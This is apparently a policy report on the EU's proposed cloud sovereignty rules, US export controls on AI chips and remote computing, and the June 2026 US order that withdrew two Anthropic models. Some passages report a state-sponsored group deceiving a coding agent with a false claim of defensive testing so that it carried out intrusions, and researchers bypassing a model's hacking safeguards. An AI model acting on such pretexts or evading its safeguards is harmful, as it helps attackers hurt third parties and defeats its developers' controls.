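Some critics think the rules would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future calculate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. Because these activities do not affect public order, governments would never assess them for foreign access or disruption. Irion and Warso also warn that the minimum level could become the maximum, because public bodies carrying out these activities must use level 1 services and the proposal does not clearly allow a city council to insist on level 3 for its own reasons.

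The Commission replies that most public services do not need strict protection, and that a risk assessment keeps the burden proportionate. Trade law is another reason to limit strict protection, because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement obliges the EU to open many public contracts to companies from other signatories, including the United States, but allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order. Irion and Warso want to remove the public-order condition or define it broadly. Removing it would let more public bodies exclude foreign-controlled providers but would weaken the EU's main legal justification for excluding them, so a broad definition looks safer. The 70% figure is a share of activities rather than spending, so it does not show how much of the market would stay open to the largest US providers.

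Their report objects that level 2 leaves room for those providers' sovereign clouds. This is awkward for the Commission, which argues elsewhere in the proposal that such products do not solve the problem. Its best defence is that level 2 sets an auditable test which today's products might fail. The strength of that defence depends on the auditors, whom the providers would choose and pay. The proposal does ban fees that depend on the result, and it excludes auditors who have recently sold the provider related services.

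The machines must be in the EU, but the level deliberately does not depend on where they were made. Irion and Warso object that software and hardware dependence are closely connected. This is clearly true in AI, where much software works best on one company's chips. But if a high level required European AI chips, hardly any AI service could reach it at present. The added-value points give some credit for European hardware, which is a much weaker incentive.

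The report also finds a gap in the rule on training. From level 2 up, foreign companies may not train AI on data generated by using the service, but the rule does not explicitly cover all the data that customers put in. In the ministry's case, the doctors' letters might be less well protected than the records of who opened them. The list of audit evidence partly closes the gap because it includes contracts that cover customer-derived data and forbid its use for improving the service. But the list is only indicative, so it would be simpler to put the prohibition in the conditions themselves, as the report recommends.

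Other critics think the act goes too far. The European Parliament's research service reports that several EU stakeholders support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and call the act discriminatory. The Commission replies that foreign-controlled companies may compete at levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 if their home country qualifies. This describes the text fairly, but level 4 excludes these companies however well they protect data. Level 3 makes a company's chances depend on its government's conduct, including laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which a US provider can't change even if its safeguards are excellent.

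Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* takes a middle position. The German digital industry association, whose members include subsidiaries of American companies, welcomes a single framework. It wants the framework to stay open to trusted partners without being weakened, and asks for objective criteria that match the sensitivity of each use.

The other complaint is about cost. Public bodies would pay for risk assessments and migrations, and providers would pay for audits. The Commission expects lower long-term IT costs and faster purchasing to offset the expense for public authorities, and it expects common rules to save companies money. Those savings are plausible for a provider that now faces different national requirements. However, a large US company can spread the price of a level 2 audit over far more customers than a small European rival can, and the simplified procedure for small firms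 does not go beyond level 1. Unless the authorities keep audits affordable, the rules could favour the companies whose market share they are meant to reduce.

### France, the EU certification scheme, China and India

France already has a comparable system. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs SecNumCloud, a qualification that has included protection against non-EU law since 2022. Providers must keep customer data in the EU and have their head office there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. CADA would use a more flexible test of control, whose results are harder to predict. A 2024 French law requires state bodies that buy commercial cloud hosting for especially sensitive data to use services with similar protection.

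SecNumCloud has no separate rules for AI models, so an AI service qualifies if its hosting does, regardless of who trained the model. The scheme also accepts foreign software under French control. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, obtained the qualification in December 2025 for a cloud built on Google's technology. This arrangement resembles the joint venture that could bring the health ministry's supplier to level 3.

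The EU has been preparing an EU-wide scheme since 2019 but has not adopted it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted a certificate for cloud services, and France wanted its top grade to require European control. The Dutch, Irish and other governments objected, and a 2024 draft dropped the ownership requirements. The Commission now proposes that the certificate cover technical security and CADA cover foreign control. Levels 2 to 4 would require the certificate once it exists. Until then, providers would use national schemes or, in countries without one, show that they meet the highest available standards. The security checks for the same EU level could therefore differ between countries.

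China controls both hosting and models. Operators of critical systems must store personal and other important data collected in China within the country, and need a security review before sending it abroad. American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer their services there through Chinese operators. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the AI can influence opinion. Technical guidance from 2024 told them to build only on registered models, a restriction with no equivalent in CADA.

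India's localization rules apply to particular kinds of data, and no general rule requires AI models to run in the country. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India, although they may process it abroad if they promptly delete the foreign copy. An AI system that checks payments for fraud could therefore run abroad, but could not keep payment data there. Cloud providers on the government's approved list must keep government data in India. American companies have joined that list, so the requirement limits where the data is kept, not who owns the provider, much like level 1 of CADA.

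### Where Parliament and the Council stand

CADA needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In June 2026, Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* predicted that the sovereignty framework would be one of their main disputes. The Council had already asked in December 2025 for common criteria for sovereign cloud services, including protection against the reach of foreign laws. Agreeing on the criteria is harder, since the Council includes the governments that disagreed about ownership in the certification scheme.

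On 11 November 2026 the European Parliament presented a report on reducing dependence on foreign cloud and AI services, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, welcomes the report as a challenge to the Commission's priorities. Cattan accuses the Commission of adopting the large technology companies' vision by putting AI first, and objects to its plan to speed up data-centre construction. Buying from European-owned providers would not settle that objection, which is about how much computing Europe should build.

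The two institutions have not yet agreed on a final text. Most of the regulation would apply a year after it came into force, and public bodies that had to change providers would then have up to another 12 months to do so. The imaginary health ministry could therefore keep its present cloud for about two years after the law came into force.

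## The case for export controls on model weights and remote computing

A European provider could pass CADA's strictest audit and still lose an American model if the US government banned its export. Supporters of export controls believe a country should have this power over the models it produces, because frontier models could help its enemies. The fullest official version of this argument is in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls. US agencies expected advanced models to speed up military planning, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons.

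The evidence is now strongest for cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Anthropic's coding agent they were doing defensive security testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical steps against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

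The spies used a model that Anthropic was running on its own service, so a ban on exporting weights or chips would not have stopped them. But running the service also let Anthropic detect the campaign. It could not monitor a copy in someone else's data centre in the same way, which is why supporters of controls worry about copies. Smugglers have to move chips physically, but BIS warned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Nobody can recall those copies, so controls on weights have to prevent the first copy from leaving.

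Another practical advantage of export licensing is that it already exists. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict goods, software and technology without a new law, and a licence can carry security conditions. By contrast, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that federal review of new models before release at home is voluntary. The department can also act quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department used the 2018 act to issue its latest rule, in November 2026, without first asking for public comment. Foreign customers may therefore learn of a restriction only when it takes effect.

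### From chips to model weights

The United States began with hardware, requiring licences from October 2022 to send certain advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that this rule also covered computers containing the chips. In October 2023 BIS added more countries and closed a gap that let Chinese companies buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". This is the US list of more than 20 countries under arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

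The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, would have extended export controls to the models themselves. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, more than almost any model had used at the time. Sending these weights to any other country would have required a licence or an exemption. The requirement did not cover open-weight models, in line with BIS's usual practice, or remote use through apps and programming interfaces. A company in Lisbon could have kept sending questions to a controlled model in Virginia, but the developer would have needed permission to put a copy in a Lisbon data centre. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 went further, because it restricted who could use the models at all.

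The rule also divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced chips. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could generally buy without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its strict existing policy for Macau and the embargoed countries. Every other country had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country's quota equalled about 50,000 H200s. A government could have doubled its quota by giving the US government security assurances, and data-centre operators that passed a US security review had larger allowances of their own. Orders of up to about 1,700 H200s per buyer per year would have needed only paperwork.

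The tiers split the EU between a favoured list, which included Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and a quota group, which included the other 17 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria. A Polish company building a data centre in Berlin would still have needed a licence, because the exemption depended on where the company had its headquarters as well as where the data centre was. But BIS would have presumed approval, and Poland's quota would not have applied. Goods and services otherwise move freely within the EU, so American law would have been the reason to put a shared European data centre in one member state rather than another.

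The US chipmakers' trade association objected that the rule set up worldwide licensing and national quotas for mainstream products, regardless of how buyers used them (SIA, 2025). Its members wanted to sell more chips, and the rule's allowance for small orders partly addressed this objection. But large orders from a bank in Warsaw and from a front company for the Chinese army would have entered the same licensing queue, and BIS would have had to tell them apart.

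### How the Diffusion Rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. This is why some accounts describe the rule as unenforced and others as rescinded. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the provisions, including 4E091, but kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the provision that applies US law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

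The long interval left exporters unsure whether the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also suspended the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned companies, which the rule had moved into a different part of the regulations. When they asked, BIS said the older restriction had stayed in force throughout and only the new controls on other buyers were on hold, according to Holland & Knight (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

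4E091 therefore never restricted any exports in practice, and the US control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. The general rules now focus on chips and their remote use.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and the company received only the results. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

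The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the old opinions partly in force but controls the chips the service depends on. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or an embargoed country, or to that company's foreign subsidiaries. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking how the chips will be used.

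Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. At 40% of their theoretical speed, which is typical of large training runs, 760 H200s would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model. The government's stated aim of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models does not by itself explain such a low limit. Its other aim, to stop them from running such models for military and intelligence purposes, explains it better, because a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many users.

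The rule also requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. An operator that has already bought its chips also needs a licence to take on a large Chinese customer. Operators that already had such a customer have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

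A separate part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporting advanced chips to these countries now requires a licence, whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence that its Brazilian competitor needs. The Brazilian company needs that licence even if it serves no one in China, which is a serious disadvantage for a government that wants domestic companies to host AI.

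The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it. Congress may also write the principle into law. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by the Republican congressman Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access.

### A Singapore data centre with a Chinese-owned tenant

The new rule removes an inconsistency between renting chips and buying them. Suppose a Singaporean company bought 4,000 H200s in 2025 and rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore-registered subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, which uses them to train language models. Before November, nobody needed a licence for this. If the subsidiary had bought the chips itself and rented only floor space, the seller would have needed a licence under rules in place since 2023, even though the machines, the building and the work would have been the same.

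The 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. The tenant's registration in Singapore makes no difference because its ultimate parent is Chinese. By 17 February the operator must obtain a licence, end the contract, or reduce the tenant to about 750 chips. Moving 400 of the chips to a second site across the border in Malaysia would not help if the two sites were "linked", meaning that they share their work over a network as one system, because BIS adds linked data centres together. If the sites were not linked, each would fall below the limit, but the tenant would struggle to train one large model across them because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The limit is easier to evade for running finished models than for training them, because separate sites can answer separate requests.

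Suppose the tenant says it only recommends products to online shoppers. The exemption would cover that work, but the same chips can train a language model, so the operator would have to inspect the tenant's work or trust its word. If the operator wants 500 more chips for a German customer, its supplier also needs a licence, simply because the chips are going to a Singaporean company in Singapore. The supplier of a US-owned data centre next door would not need that licence, though the data centre would still need one to serve the Chinese tenant.

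Much of the political pressure for the rule stems from the activities of one company, Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Smuggling chips to China was already illegal, so the remedy for that is better enforcement, but renting them out was legal until BIS changed the rule.

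### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried before to keep software from foreigners, and into the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Customs officials investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then PGP's supporters had published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version into a computer. Meanwhile, American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption in the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

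US export controls on encryption failed because the knowledge was already public. Academic journals had printed the mathematics since the 1970s, one capable programmer could turn it into a product, and any personal computer could run it. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using the weakened keys that the controls had required for exported software.

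Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, copies spread much as PGP did, and a licence requirement mainly restrains people willing to comply. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for open weights is consistent with this experience, and proposals to limit Chinese open-weight models face the same difficulty. The comparison with PGP is weaker for the largest open models, which need expensive machines that few individuals own.

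Closed weights differ from encryption because a published paper on how a company trained its model does not contain the weights. Anyone who wants an equivalent model has to train one, which takes thousands of scarce chips. Chips differ even more from encryption, because a country cannot copy them and only a few factories can make the best ones. But theft would put a closed model in the same position as PGP within hours. Controls on closed weights therefore depend on the developers' own security, since an export licence does not stop an intruder from breaking into a server in California.

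Knowledge of how to train models cheaply also spreads. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers now gain much of their progress from more efficient methods, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its US rivals. This weakens any plan to deny China advanced AI permanently, but the Diffusion Rule aimed only for a delay. BIS set its allowances for approved operators about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind what it expected frontier models to require, so that there would be time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the strongest weights spread. The delay is worth little unless governments and developers use it for that work.

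### Do controls send customers to China?

Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could be dangerous in hostile hands, but think denying access makes things worse. They argue that chip controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away, and that cutting off foreign users then led other governments to see American AI as unreliable. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

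The June order can't have caused that rise, because it came only weeks before Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figure. For nearly all of the period, the United States restricted chips but left foreigners free to use its models. Low prices and downloadable weights are a simpler explanation. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and the figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Google. The argument about trust is stronger, since a customer who has lost a service overnight has a reason to prepare for it happening again, whatever the competing model costs.

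Defenders of controls can reply that a chip shortage does slow Chinese companies. Chatham House criticizes the policy but concedes that the evidence suggests it limits these companies' computing power. A gap also remained in hacking, one of the abilities that worry Washington most. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in about 20 on average. The test does not show how much of that gap is due to export controls.

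Relaxing the controls may not win customers back either. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made H200 sales to China subject to case-by-case review, replacing a presumption of denial. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing then discouraged its AI companies from buying the chips, to create demand for Chinese ones. China evidently wants to be self-sufficient whether or not Washington offers to sell. The change also makes American policy hard to understand, since the government will now consider allowing sales to China of the same chips whose rental to Chinese companies in Singapore it has begun to restrict.

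The critics' case is most persuasive against measures that affect friendly countries, such as the quotas for Poland and Portugal or the June order. The remote-access rule mostly spares European customers, who can still rent chips and use American models. It places the burden on Southeast Asia and Brazil. BIS needs those governments' help because American inspectors cannot search a data centre in Malaysia without permission. To get that help, the rule provides for import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Chatham House had recommended checking who uses advanced systems through the cloud, but under rules agreed with allies, because unilateral controls leave gaps between jurisdictions.

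## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to withdraw an AI model already in public use. The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by turning both off for everyone. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic or from unnamed officials and company insiders, who disagree about why the government acted and how much warning it gave.

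### From the executive order to the shutdown

In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House prepared an executive order on such models but abruptly postponed it in late May. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

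The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government could choose those partners together. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

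Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, nearly two months before the framework was due. They share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

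Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Fortune (2026). Another unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

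Accounts of the next day conflict too. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Officials said they had already spent hours asking for cooperation. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei reportedly told officials that the bypass was narrow. The two sides seem to agree that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable voluntarily, but to disagree about whether it had a fair chance to respond.

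Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. in an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carried by News Times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

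### Why Americans lost access too

Under US export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is exporting it to that person's home country. Even a conversation can count. The regulations treat people on ordinary work visas as foreign persons, but not permanent residents or recognised refugees. Under Lutnick's letter, an American engineer in Ohio could have kept using Fable, while an Indian colleague on a work visa in the same office could not. The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

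Anthropic could not separate these users. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Location checks like GitHub's would not have helped, because they do not show a customer's nationality. Business accounts make nationality harder to verify, because one contract may cover thousands of employees. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that global firms might have to decide by citizenship which lawyers could use which tools. Anthropic might have built a way to verify American citizenship given months to prepare, but it had only a few hours.

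Customers could not keep Fable by using another company's cloud, because Anthropic also had to withdraw it from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Choosing a data centre in Frankfurt would not have helped a customer in Germany, since Germany was a foreign destination and most of the customer's staff would have been foreign persons. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 if it was good enough for their work.

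### How the models came back

Anthropic contested the grounds for the order from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

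Its later post, in which it disclosed that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, was slightly less favourable to Fable. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that the Amazon report revealed no special danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

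Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos came back before Fable, despite having fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

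On 30 June the department lifted the requirement for both models. It wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, about two and a half weeks after it was taken offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos than the approved American ones, because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

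### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

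The department has often sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote access as not being an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. A Fable user in Madrid receives answers but no copy of the model. A blog essay from the Harvard Law Review adds that an account gives someone only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and that BIS has said potential access is not a release of technology. The department could reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves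 controlled technology. That argument would support controls on those answers more easily than a ban that also covers harmless uses such as editing a letter.

The model's status under export law was just as uncertain. The law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had been meant to control model weights, but Anthropic was not sending its weights to customers.

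Mayer Brown takes the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill that would extend export controls to remote access, as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This is fairly weak evidence, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

The order's worldwide scope is the hardest part to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in named countries. The department had some reason to look beyond China, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Berlin, but that is a much weaker reason to require a licence for every user in Berlin. Mayer Brown nevertheless accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for finding a risk.

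Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick many of these questions in a letter on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

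### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. The claim might have been hard to prove, since Fable had been public for only three days before the shutdown.

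Legion asked the court to set the order aside. Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has a stronger case arguing that the department lacked the power to act than arguing that it misjudged the danger.

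Legion dropped the suit in July, after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The remote-access rule of November also left the legal question open, because it controls chips and does not classify using a model as an export.

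### Reactions in Europe and elsewhere

The G7 summit in Evian, France, began a few days after the shutdown. President Emmanuel Macron said there that France would not buy models from American companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", as DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, even though the order had cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Amodei, who also attended, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

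In France, the order quickly became an argument in the campaign for the 2027 presidential election. Bruno Retailleau, one of the candidates, called it a "wake-up call". Gabriel Attal, the candidate of Macron's party, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, said that AI was now infrastructure like electricity, and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The far-right politicians Jordan Bardella of France and Geert Wilders of the Netherlands also called for AI sovereignty.

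The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building its own AI. In Germany, Clemens Fuest, who heads the ifo economic research institute, called for more European data centres, chip factories and energy supply. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, was unusual in arguing that Europe was better off without these models because they posed security risks.

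AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that the immediate damage would be limited, because other models could do most of the work Europeans would have used Fable for, and few public services or critical systems relied on American models yet. It correctly predicted that access would return. It identified cybersecurity as the main risk, because defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. The EU had already waited about two months longer than the first American organisations for access to the original Mythos.

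### An emergency stop or an arbitrary switch

Officials could reasonably have thought they had little time. A respected company had told them that the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities did not work, and the model was open to the public. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests a government might apply. It could consider whether the model gives an adversary something that other models don't, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread.

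That concern is less pressing for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for one that anyone can download, because Anthropic could have cut off access later if new evidence had appeared. But attackers would have kept any flaws they had already found, and a rival could have used Fable's answers to train its own model. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a very critical article from the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

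Critics objected most to how the government imposed the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that officials may have been punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon's measures were illegal and stemmed from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling makes the suspicion about the June order easier to understand, but it concerned a different department and law. The Commerce Department also lifted its order fairly quickly,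 which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt the company.

The bypass does not easily explain the restriction on foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. AI Frontiers finds it plausible that officials wanted Fable offline for everyone and used export law because it was available. If so, the order achieved its purpose, but under a law written for something else. A pause of a few days while experts checked Amazon's report would have been defensible. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a clear and transparent process set out in law.

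### The release process since June

On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it instead of the open launch the company had planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

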